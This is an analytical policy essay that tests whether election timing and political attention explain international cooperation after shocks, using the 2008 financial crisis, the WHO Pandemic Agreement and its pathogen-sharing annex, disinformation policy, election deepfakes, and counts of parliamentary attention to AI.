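The 2007–08 financial crisis was a shared shock, because banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at about the same time. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Washington on 15 November 2008, eleven days after an American presidential election and with the outgoing president as host. This was a very bad date according to the timing hypothesis, but they still agreed on a programme of reform. In April 2009 they turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system. Basel III, a set of stricter capital requirements for banks, followed in 2010. Each country writes this standard into its own rules, so legislatures did not have to approve a treaty. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) attributes the response to harm that fell on all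 the major economies alike, well-understood causes, and institutions that already existed. It adds that poorer countries had little influence over rules that affected them too. The crisis suggests that a severe enough shock can lead to cooperation despite an unfavourable electoral calendar, but every country represented in Washington was also losing money, so interests and attention again coincided.

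### Cases chosen because a treaty followed

The Option Space concludes from its cases that a shock is more likely to lead to an agreement if a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political incentives are aligned, and solutions are available. The list is plausible, but its five conditions outnumber the successful treaties in the comparison. Some of the conditions also overlap, since harm that crosses borders helps align incentives.

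Selection is a more serious problem. Chernobyl and the ozone hole are famous in discussions of AI because treaties followed them, so they cannot show how often shocks fail to produce treaties. Suppose that 5 of 100 shocks lead to treaties, and that a capable institution existed in all five cases. The institutions would seem to explain the successes. But if one also existed in 60 of the 95 failures, only 8 percent of the shocks with an institution in place led to a treaty. Calculating the real figure requires counting the failures, as the 85-country study of natural disasters tried to do for national policy.

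Both comparisons include shocks that led to little international cooperation. The Option Space covers events chosen because they were well documented, often cited in debates about AI and varied in how much cooperation followed, including Three Mile Island. Wilkinson and colleagues include WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and demanded a ransom to unlock them. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the lack of any international institution with the authority or procedures to respond. A treaty would also have needed the cooperation of states that carry out such attacks, and investigators eventually traced WannaCry to a group linked to North Korea.

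Choosing nuclear accidents by severity alone would give a fairer sample, but only Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated at the top level of the international scale, and only Chernobyl led to new treaties. Two cases are too few to estimate how often severe accidents lead to treaties, and lowering the threshold would add accidents that few people heard about.

Accidents at a reactor near Leningrad in 1975 and at another Chernobyl unit in 1982 had already exposed major weaknesses in the type of reactor that exploded in 1986. According to Fischer's history, Soviet authorities knew of the defects and did little or nothing about them. These accidents opened no policy window abroad because other governments did not know enough to react. Any count of AI shocks will similarly miss some incidents, since companies hold most of the information about how their systems fail.

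## Pandemics: a shared shock and a slow treaty

COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months in early 2020, so it is a better test of a shared shock than any nuclear accident. Governments agreed on two conventions within five months of Chernobyl. After COVID-19 appeared, they took almost two years to decide to negotiate a treaty and another three and a half to adopt one. By early December 2026 they had not opened it for signature.

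### Panic and neglect

Health officials describe how governments treat epidemics as "panic and neglect." Governments offer money and promises during an outbreak, and both dwindle once it ends. This pattern closely resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, except that each new disease restarts it.

In 2003 SARS, a severe respiratory disease, spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries and killed almost 800 people. The World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995 but had made little progress. After SARS they finished it in two years, adopting new Regulations in May 2005 that took effect in June 2007. As in the ozone talks, a shock sped up a process that was already under way.

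Under the 2005 Regulations, countries must report any event that could become an international emergency, whatever the disease, and maintain the laboratories and staff to detect one. They had until 2012 to build these systems, and most missed the deadline. Governments could agree to a reporting rule once, while attention was high, but laboratories need funding every year, even when few politicians are thinking about epidemics.

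Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa from 2014 to 2016. Several independent panels criticised WHO for reacting late, and in 2016 WHO set up a new emergencies programme. The US Congress had approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funding in December 2014, part of it for detecting diseases abroad. By early 2018 that money was running out, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was planning to scale back its work in 39 of 49 countries.

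American support for WHO itself has also risen and fallen, but because of changes of president. The United States gave notice in July 2020 that it would leave, retracted the notice on 20 January 2021 and revived the plan on 20 January 2025 with an executive order, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (Federal Register, 2025). It left on 22 January 2026. According to a fact sheet from HHS, the US health department, the country had recently paid an average of about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, and it has ended both.

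Neglect could explain the cuts planned after Ebola, but the American withdrawal from WHO was a mismatch in direction. The United States first gave notice at the height of the pandemic, when hardly any subject had more of its government's attention. The order cites WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the influence of other member states and the size of American payments. Each reversal came with a change of president.

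### From the decision to the vote

On 1 December 2021, days after the Omicron variant appeared, the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, agreed by consensus to negotiate a pandemic accord. The Assembly was meeting in special session, only the second in WHO's history according to UN News (2021). WHO's *World Health Assembly Special Session Wrap Up* (2021) gives the timetable: discussion of a working draft in August 2022, a progress report in May 2023 and a final text in May 2024.

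Negotiators kept to this timetable until the last step. The table sets the talks beside political events in the countries taking part.

| Date | Talks on pandemic rules | Elections and governments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WHO members decide to negotiate | The United States is back in WHO and takes part |
| May–June 2024 | The Assembly has no final text, but amends the Health Regulations | India and South Africa vote, Britain calls an election, the EU is about to vote |
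| November 2024 | WHO officials say the text will not be ready under President Biden | Donald Trump wins the US election |
| January 2025 | Talks continue | The United States stops negotiating |
| May 2025 | The Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement, without one annex | Poland is between the two rounds of a presidential election |
| July 2025 | Talks on the annex begin | The United States rejects the amended Regulations |
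| January 2026 | Annex talks continue | The United States leaves WHO |
| May 2026 | The Assembly extends the annex talks by a year | The United States is absent |

The full Assembly adopted the Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025. Slovakia had insisted on a vote in committee the evening before, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement*. PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, reported the result as 124 in favour, none against and 11 abstentions, which means 59 of the 194 members did not vote. IISD lists Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Russia, Iran and Israel among the abstainers.

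Three and a half years is not unusually long for a treaty. The Option Space notes that governments took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and 14 months, with special fast-track methods, to agree on the Mine Ban Treaty. They agreed on the Chernobyl conventions much faster, but those required far less than the Pandemic Agreement. The delay after the Pandemic Agreement's adoption is more unusual.

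### The annex on sharing pathogens

In May 2025 governments put off the hardest question, how countries should share dangerous pathogens and what they should get in return. They left it to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, known as PABS. Countries cannot sign the Agreement until the Assembly approves this annex, and the Agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

The dispute arises because new diseases often appear in countries that do not make vaccines. Laboratories there isolate a virus and send out samples or publish its genetic sequence, and companies elsewhere use these to develop vaccines and tests. During COVID-19, many poorer countries shared samples quickly but received vaccines late. The Agreement's sharing provisions, which cannot take effect without the annex, would have participating manufacturers donate at least 10 percent of their vaccines, treatments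 and tests to WHO in an emergency and reserve another 10 percent for it at cost (Cullinan 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

Negotiators had two proposals before them in July 2026, which Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compared for a German political foundation. Both provide for a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, binding contracts, and identifiers that let people trace a sequence back to the original sample. They differ on who controls the material and when a company's obligations begin:

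- In the African countries' "federated" model, the country or region that finds a pathogen keeps control of the samples and raw data. A manufacturer has to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before it gets access.
- The EU's "hybrid" model would connect the laboratories and databases that already exist, some of them open, under common rules. Obligations would vary with the route to access and the use.

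A country that finds a virus wants the contract signed before it shares the sequence, because once the sequence is public it has nothing left to bargain with. Companies would rather not take on obligations for material that may never become a product. The EU and other industrialised countries argue that contracts applying in full from the earliest research would burden small firms and encourage scientists to bypass the system. More than 80 developing countries nevertheless submitted draft contracts in December 2025, and in May 2026 the Assembly explicitly made developing legally binding contracts part of the negotiators' task.

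James Love, who directs a group that campaigns for access to medicines, argues in a briefing note for the negotiators, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), that both sides are looking for leverage in the wrong place. A virus usually turns up in several countries, so a company refused access by one can get it from another. Love thinks governments should instead impose the obligation when they authorise or buy a product, because a manufacturer cannot avoid that step. Pakistan's delegate answered a similar point at the November 2026 talks, saying that availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share with more confidence if they can see what they get in return.

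Love is probably right that a company can often find a virus elsewhere. But his remedy depends on the governments of the main markets, mostly rich countries, insisting on doses for others during a pandemic. Those governments put their own populations first in 2021, so poorer countries have reason to want a guarantee they can enforce themselves.

After two weeks of talks that ended on 13 November 2026, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, the first signatures will come more than seven years after COVID-19 began.

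### Did elections do the damage?

Election timing alone does not explain why governments missed the May 2024 deadline for the pandemic treaty. During the week of the Assembly, South Africa voted and India finished voting. Britain had just called an election, and the EU was about to elect its Parliament. But on 1 June, the last day of the Assembly, the same governments adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations, although those talks had also come close to collapse. The amendments differed from the treaty mainly in that they revised an instrument every member already accepted and did not set up a system for sharing pathogens.

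The US election of November 2024 has a better claim. That month, after the talks deadlocked, WHO officials said governments would not finish the text during the Biden administration, according to *‘A Healthy Reset’*, an article in the conservative American outlet The Daily Signal. On taking office, President Trump ordered an end to American participation. Once the withdrawal was complete, the secretaries of state and health, Rubio and Kennedy (2026), presented it as a promise the president had kept in their statement *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization*.

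But negotiators had almost three years with the American government taking part, and they missed their deadline five months before the vote. After the United States stopped negotiating, the others finished the main text within four months. It is unclear from the record whether losing a large country with a powerful drug industry made agreement easier or the approaching Assembly added urgency.

Elsewhere, elections seem to have mattered little. Of the 11 countries that abstained in May 2025, only Poland was holding a national election. Election campaigns delayed typical EU laws by about three weeks, while the annex has been under negotiation for 17 months without the United States.

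The American election did change what the agreement can achieve. A treaty does not bind a country that stays out, and many of the largest vaccine makers are American. This may strengthen the case for the contracts that developing countries want, since a company could sign one with WHO whatever its government thought. The election also prevented consensus in other negotiations. The UN General Assembly was due to approve a declaration on pandemics by consensus on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few other countries objected, partly because the text mentioned the annex talks. The Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to three, with two abstentions (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026).

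### Rules that take effect unless a government objects

The amended Health Regulations needed much less political attention at home than the Agreement does. Under WHO's constitution, regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, whereas a treaty binds only those that ratify it. According to South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, members had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or enter reservations. The amendments took effect for the rest on 19 September, less than 16 months after their adoption. The Agreement's text, adopted in May 2025, had not reached the signing stage 18 months later.

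This procedure reverses the effect of inattention. A government distracted by a campaign or a scandal fails to ratify a treaty, but it also fails to reject an amendment, and so becomes bound by it. When silence counts as consent, it matters much less whether governments are paying attention at the same time.

A government that does pay attention can still opt out easily. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. In a statement published by HHS, the secretaries of health and state objected that the amendments expanded WHO's authority and could interfere with the country's right to make its own health policy. They noted that, without a rejection, the amendments would have bound the United States even after it left WHO. A few other countries also rejected them. The opt-out rule therefore helps only when a government is inattentive rather than opposed.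 It exists only because governments gave WHO this power in advance, in 1946.

### Fading attention or conflicting interests

People close to the talks do worry about how long they take. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the final stage of the main negotiations, called a long negotiation "quite risky" because the diplomats and experts who began it leave (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). She also said that wars and the American withdrawal had repeatedly intruded on the talks. Six weeks later she was due to return as co-chair of the annex talks, so governments evidently wanted her experience back.

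Attention was unequal as well as fleeting. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalled in the same conversation that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts while an African country might send one or two. So African governments pooled their experts and negotiated as a group of 47. That gave them influence, though a position agreed by 47 governments is presumably slow to change.

There is less evidence that fading attention blocks the annex. Officials have held nine formal rounds of talks since July 2025, several lasting a week or two, and heads of government called for the annex in the UN declaration. A 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Cullinan calls the fastest yet, and the return of mpox have reminded negotiators of the danger. Neither outbreak produced a deal, although both have burdened African governments much more than European ones.

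Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations at the September 2026 round saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests and may be inclined to describe delay favorably. Even so, delegations that say this are going slowly because they think a bad annex would be worse than a late one, not because they lack time.

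The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, instead sees the obstacle as ideological. He told members of the European Parliament that the whole Agreement is "kept hostage by this annex". Both descriptions concern what the two camps want more than when they were paying attention. Negotiators made little progress on pathogen sharing in 2022, when the pandemic was still under way and attention was high, and little in 2025, when attention was low, so the obstacle is unlikely to be a matter of timing.

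A defender of the timing hypothesis could reply that nobody tried to settle the question when attention was at its peak. Leaders had the strongest reason to make concessions in 2020 and 2021, but there was no negotiating body and no text to sign. By the time a text existed, the emergency was over. This objection is fair, and it makes COVID-19 a less clean test than it seems, because there was never a workable text while countries were paying attention at the same time.

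An earlier text would probably not have been better received, though. In 2021 rich governments were under heavy pressure at home to vaccinate their own people first, so a promise to hand over a fifth of production would have been hardest to make then. In Putnam's terms, public attention may have shrunk their win-sets just when poorer countries would have demanded most. COVID-19 also drew governments' attention to different parts of the problem, with rich countries wanting samples sooner and poor countries wanting vaccines sooner. A similar difference made a bargain possible at the Bonn summit. Here the obvious bargain is to trade samples for vaccines, but it is hard to settle who has to deliver first.

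The dispute over sharing probably harmed the treaty most, the American election much less, and fading attention least. Elections decided which countries would join, and attention helps to explain why the talks started in 2021 rather than in 2016, after Ebola. Neither explains why the annex is still unfinished after five years of on-and-off talks about the same exchange.

An agreement on AI could run into similar bargaining. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that most developing countries depend on the United States or China for advanced AI, and that many care more about access to computing power and technology than about rules. They may therefore ask for access in return for accepting limits or reporting incidents, as African governments ask for vaccines in return for viruses. WHO's members made their treaty depend on settling the terms of that exchange, so a country that was ready to sign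 in May 2025 could not. The ozone negotiators avoided this by letting governments join the Vienna Convention while the argument over CFCs continued.

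## Disinformation: policy that follows elections

Election campaigns usually draw politicians' attention away from other subjects, as Germany's 2013 campaign did with the EU's emission limits for cars. Disinformation, or false material spread to deceive, is an exception because elections are among its main targets. Governments tend to take it up in the months before a national vote, and again afterwards if someone seems to have interfered. This pattern suggests that 2024 should have been a very good year for joint action, since the United States, the EU, Britain, India, Mexico and South Africa all voted. Governments did sign up to a common instrument that year, but the United States left it the year after.

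### From the 2016 votes to the EU's Code

Western concern about disinformation dates largely from two votes in 2016, Britain's June referendum on leaving the EU and the American presidential election in November. In the American election, a St Petersburg company called the Internet Research Agency ran thousands of fake social media accounts, and Russian military intelligence leaked emails it had stolen from Democrats. The evidence of Russian interference in the referendum is much thinner, partly because the British government never looked for it, as Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained. The committee sent its report to the prime minister in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the December general election, and it came out only in July 2020.

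The EU began with a voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, which companies including Facebook, Google and Twitter signed in October 2018, seven months before elections to the European Parliament. The European Commission later found shortcomings in how the Code worked, and in May 2021 it issued guidance on how to improve it. On 16 June 2022, 34 signatories presented a revised Code with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, such as cutting off advertising income to people who spread disinformation and giving researchers access to platforms' data. Signatories could still choose which commitments to accept, but they now had to report on them, and a permanent task-force chaired by the Commission could adapt the Code to new developments.

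The Code then gained legal weight through the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections. The signatories asked for this in October 2024. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) describes the arrangement, which took effect on 1 July 2025. Regulators may treat full adherence to the Code as a suitable way of reducing the risks the Act covers, and independent auditors check compliance every year. The main gap is X, formerly Twitter, which left the Code in 2023. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* names it as the only major platform outside the Code, though the Act still applies to it.

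Elections explain some of these dates better than others. The first Code came shortly before one European election, and the request for legal status came shortly after the next. But the revision, which made the largest changes, took place in 2021 and 2022, about midway between the two elections. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine kept disinformation in the news during those years, and the Commission had officials assigned to work on it between elections as well.

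EU countries also hold national elections at different times, which slows ordinary EU lawmaking but may help disinformation policy. According to EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organisation that tracks disinformation, in September 2025 the EU was running pre-election stress tests with platforms for Moldova, a candidate for membership, while Dutch authorities were preparing to meet the same companies about their own October election. With 27 member countries, an election is nearly always coming up somewhere, so officials rarely go long without using the system.

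### The American offices

The American response was faster and came from both parties. In December 2016, weeks after the election, Congress gave the State Department's Global Engagement Center the task of countering propaganda by foreign governments (Cogan, 2024, *The Department of State Announces Initiatives to Counter Foreign State Information Manipulation*). Until then the center had worked against terrorist messaging. The FBI set up a Foreign Influence Task Force in autumn 2017, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their voting systems, followed in November 2018. In December 2019 Congress provided for a Foreign Malign Influence Center in the intelligence services. DiResta and Jurecic (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of America's Response to Foreign Election Meddling*, note that Donald Trump was president when all three of these later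 bodies were created.

The consensus broke down over the 2020 election. Iran, Russia and China all ran influence operations, but the false claims that spread furthest, such as those about rigged voting machines, came mainly from Americans, including the president. CISA ran a website correcting rumours about the vote. After election day it repeated that the vote had been secure, and Trump fired its director. After Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2022, a new subcommittee began investigating the agencies and the academics who had worked with them. By the 2024 campaign, CISA and the FBI had cut back their contacts with technology companies.

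The offices closed in quick succession:

- In December 2024, with Joe Biden still in office, Congress let the Global Engagement Center's mandate lapse. The State Department moved its work to a smaller office.
- On 5 February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI task force on her first day. CISA put its disinformation staff on leave that month.
- On 16 April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's successor office.
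- In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Much of its work went to other offices, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), which is sharply critical of the cuts.

The Commission endorsed the new legal status of its Code on 13 February 2025, eight days after Bondi's order. The next day Vice President JD Vance told the Munich Security Conference that Europe's gravest threat came from within, and attacked its governments for restricting speech. The EU and the United States were both giving disinformation policy close attention in the same fortnight, but were moving in opposite directions.

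### The Framework of January 2024

The State Department launched its Framework to Counter Foreign State Information Manipulation on 18 January 2024. It grew out of earlier arrangements, including a memorandum with North Macedonia that was already in place by June 2023. Countries that endorsed the Framework accepted five areas of work:

1. National strategies that protect both free expression and elections.
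2. A government institution to lead the work.
3. Tools for detecting manipulation that partner governments could use together.
4. Support for independent media, fact-checkers and public education.
5. Cooperation through international organisations.

Britain and Canada endorsed it jointly with the United States in February. Other governments each signed a memorandum with Washington, promising to share information about foreign operations and to train one another's analysts. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called Romania the nineteenth country to join when it signed on 21 June 2024, according to the transcript in ACTMedia's *The United States of America and Romania Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). James Rubin, who ran the Global Engagement Center, later put the number at about 22, in Europe and Africa.

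That was quick for so many governments, and they did not all have to attend to the subject at once, because each signed when it was ready. The texts were also undemanding, and no legislature had to ratify them. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Memorandum of Understanding on countering foreign state information manipulation* calls the two sides "Participants" who "have reached the following understandings", wording diplomats use when they do not intend to create legal obligations.

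This made the Framework equally easy to sign and to leave. In Putnam's terms, the Biden administration had skipped the domestic table. A treaty would have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and House Republicans were already attacking the office that was to carry it out. The memoranda hid this lack of domestic support until the government changed. Sweden signed in December 2024, after Trump's victory and in the same month that the Center lost its mandate, and its memorandum lasted about nine months.

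In early September 2025 the State Department told European governments that it was ending the memoranda. Rubin called this a "unilateral act of disarmament", according to The Independent's *US ‘terminates agreements with Europe’ to help fight disinformation from hostile states*. Because each memorandum was between the United States and one other government, none of them linked the remaining signatories to each other. The European signatories still had the EU's own systems for countering disinformation, but an African government that had signed mainly for American training had less to fall back on.

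Aligned election dates would hardly have saved the Framework, because the winner of the US election would still have opposed it even if every signatory had voted on 5 November 2024. The electoral calendar determined when the reversal happened. The Framework resembles the weak treaties in Battaglini and Harstad's model, where compliance depends on who wins the next election, but it had no sanctions and there is no sign that anyone signed it to win votes.

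National interests in the ordinary sense do not explain the change much better. Russia, China and Iran gave the United States as much reason for concern in 2025 as in 2024. Hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard had targeted Trump's own campaign. But the new governing party had a different view of what the offices were for.

### The free-speech objection

Rubio accused the State Department office of spending millions of dollars "to actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". Darren Beattie, a senior State Department official, said the Center had been "embarrassingly ineffective on its own terms". Senator Chuck Grassley called the FBI task force "highly politicized", and Kristi Noem, then incoming homeland security secretary, said CISA had strayed "far off mission", as Newsday reported.

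There is a serious argument behind these statements. Once Americans share a Russian post, a request to remove it affects their speech too. Because the government can regulate the platform, the company may take an official's request as an order. Somebody also has to decide what is false. In early 2021 Facebook was removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, but it stopped in May because the question of the virus's origin had become respectable. The Global Engagement Center had also given a grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation whose ratings for advertisers put several American conservative news sites among the riskiest. The grant was for work abroad, but those sites understandably objected.

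American courts have not settled the matter. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the plaintiffs argued that officials had pressed platforms into censoring posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held in June 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue, so it did not rule on whether the officials had broken the law.

DiResta and Jurecic regard the attacks on the offices as baseless and politically motivated. DiResta has a stake in the dispute because she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the research groups under investigation. Still, they grant that officials sometimes misidentified foreign operations, that the threat was at times exaggerated, and that there are legitimate questions about how far government should be involved. They argue that an administration worried about these problems could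 have published more of the teams' work or hired new people to run them. This seems right, if incomplete. Limiting officials' contact with platforms would have met most of the objection, and the agencies had largely done so before the 2024 vote. It is harder to see how ending an agreement with Finland about Russian operations protected Americans' freedom of speech.

But the administration also objects to what European governments themselves do. Romania, which had signed the Framework in June 2024, annulled the first round of its presidential election that December, after its intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. Many European officials saw this as defending the election, while Vance cited it in Munich as an example of what was wrong with Europe. The United States later openly supported right-wing and Eurosceptic candidates and parties in Germany,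 Poland and Romania, according to EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies. In December 2025 the administration barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. Better timing will not reconcile governments that disagree about whether a measure protects an election or corrupts it.

The United States has since partly resumed this work. In a cable leaked in spring 2026, Rubio told embassies to "take an assertive stance" against foreign propaganda, recruit local influencers and coordinate with the military's psychological operations units. *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), from the Washington foreign-policy institute FDD, welcomes this as a sign of renewed effort. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, notes that Rubio had closed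 the office that could have organised the work, and doubts that embassies can expose well-funded campaigns with the tools the cable suggests, such as the user-written notes on X. The cable, sent during a war with Iran, was about anti-American messages abroad, whereas the Framework had been largely about protecting democratic countries' elections. A European government could work with the United States on some of this, but under a different agreement.

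### Two audio fakes and a company accord

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake. It spread during the legal quiet period before the vote, when the media could do little to answer it, and Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer, with about 18 percent of the vote to Smer's 23. Commentators abroad presented this as the first election swung by a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik disputed that in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024). Slovak politicians had been spreading similar stories for years, to voters with little trust in institutions, and nobody can separate the recording's effect from the effect of those stories.

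On 21 January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November instead of voting in that week's primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, announced 18 days later that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, which makes most such robocalls illegal without the recipient's consent. It could move this fast because it already had the law, the staff and the authority. The consultant behind the calls, Steve Kramer, said he had wanted to alert people to the danger of AI. If so, he was a policy entrepreneur who created a focusing event himself. The FCC fined him $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

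In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to disclose AI content in political advertisements, but it never adopted the proposal. In September the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, decided against writing new rules and said that its existing ban on impersonating opponents also applied to AI. Congress passed nothing on the subject before the vote.

Companies reached a common position more easily than governments did. At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, 20 of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, pledged to work on detecting and labelling deceptive AI content about elections and to share what they learned. They did not promise to ban such content. The accord was voluntary and dealt with the 2024 elections, which made it quick to agree on. It left no commitments in force for later elections.

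### Attention ahead of the harm

The feared wave of AI fakes mostly did not arrive in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes that *WIRED* magazine collected that year. Half were not meant to deceive, and the makers of the rest could have cheaply produced equally misleading content without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and EU elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers rated.

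These counts cover only content that people noticed. They provide little evidence about fake articles and bot accounts, for which foreign operations used AI in 2024, and none about private conversations with chatbots. Experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025 found that talking to a chatbot shifted voters' preferences more than political advertisements usually do. Governments may therefore have worried early and about the wrong use of AI. Early attention still had some value, because platforms and election officials were looking for fakes when they appeared.

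American campaigns began using AI on a large scale only in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in 2024. In May 2026 it counted 33 such advertisements and $19.7 million in spending, about 1 percent of what campaigns for Congress and governor had spent by then. By 11 October it had found 220 advertisements and $137 million in spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

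That multiple may be too high, because the group started its detailed count only in 2026 and may have missed more advertisements in 2024. The figures measure what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, including those that use AI only for a single stock image, such as a handshake. At the other extreme, Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an advertisement in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue about God and gender.

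More than 70 percent of the videos carried no notice that they were made with AI. The true share is probably higher, because the group finds some of these advertisements by searching for the notice. Yet more than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, most of them requiring a label, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Kansas and Missouri had no such rule, and neither did the federal government. Goldin (2026) found in the Associated Press report *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that the state laws had not ended unlabelled advertisements.

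Republican groups accounted for about 90 percent of the advertisements, so the party in power in Washington has little reason to restrict them. State politics has been less partisan, and conservative Mississippi is among the states that require labels. Opinion may also change, since campaigns were still wary of AI in November 2025 for fear of a backlash, according to a study that PolitiFact cites.

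Europe had meanwhile tightened its rules. An EU law on the transparency of political advertising took full effect in October 2025, and Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements there because they considered the law unworkable. A year later, their American services allowed AI-made attack advertisements. In early 2024, American and European officials had both wanted common standards for AI content in elections, but there was hardly any AI-made political advertising to regulate. By the time there was, only the Europeans still wanted common standards.

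## Measurements of which AI risks governments attend to

The EU and the United States disagreed openly about disinformation. For most other AI risks, finding out whether governments attend to different things, or at different times, requires counting what politicians and officials say and write. Researchers have done this for parliaments, UN speeches, official documents, tweets and the press. Their counts show that governments differ in how much they discuss AI and which risks they raise, but provide very little evidence about whether attention peaks in the same months in different countries.

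### How much legislatures talk about AI

The best-known series comes from Stanford University's yearly AI Index. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Stanford HAI, 2025) counted how many legislative sessions in 75 countries and territories had the words "artificial intelligence" in their records. The total rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the 2016 figure. Spain had the most in 2024, with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. The term did not come up in 18 of the 75 places.

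These figures are a poor guide to which countries care most. A session counts once whether it includes a day-long debate on AI or a single passing remark, so a parliament that sits often, or publishes the minutes of many committees, will rank high regardless of how interested its members are in AI. That may be why Spain accounts for a sixth of the total. The method also changes between editions. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted separate remarks in Canada's House of Commons, so one debate could add many to the count. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead counts new laws in the G20 countries and witnesses at US congressional hearings, and the country-by-country series seems to stop at 2024.

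The witness figures suggest how long attention can last in one country. Eighteen witnesses appeared at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Under Downs's cycle, one would expect a steep fall by the third year after ChatGPT, but the number of witnesses did not fall that much. If attention has held up as well elsewhere, policy windows for AI may be long enough to overlap even if they open at different times. But hearings on AI aren't necessarily about its dangers, and 37 percent of witnesses in the latest Congress came from industry.

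In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used word lists in each language to search 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They measured AI's share of all speeches to account for how busy parliaments were. Speeches that touched on AI or automation rose from 1.06 percent of the total in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. The true share is probably a little lower because the word lists were deliberately broad.

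The study's detailed analysis covers only AI's effects on work. The share of AI speeches that dealt with jobs, skills or productivity rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent, and Taiwan and Singapore discussed the subject most. The study does not cover cyberattacks, loss of control or China.

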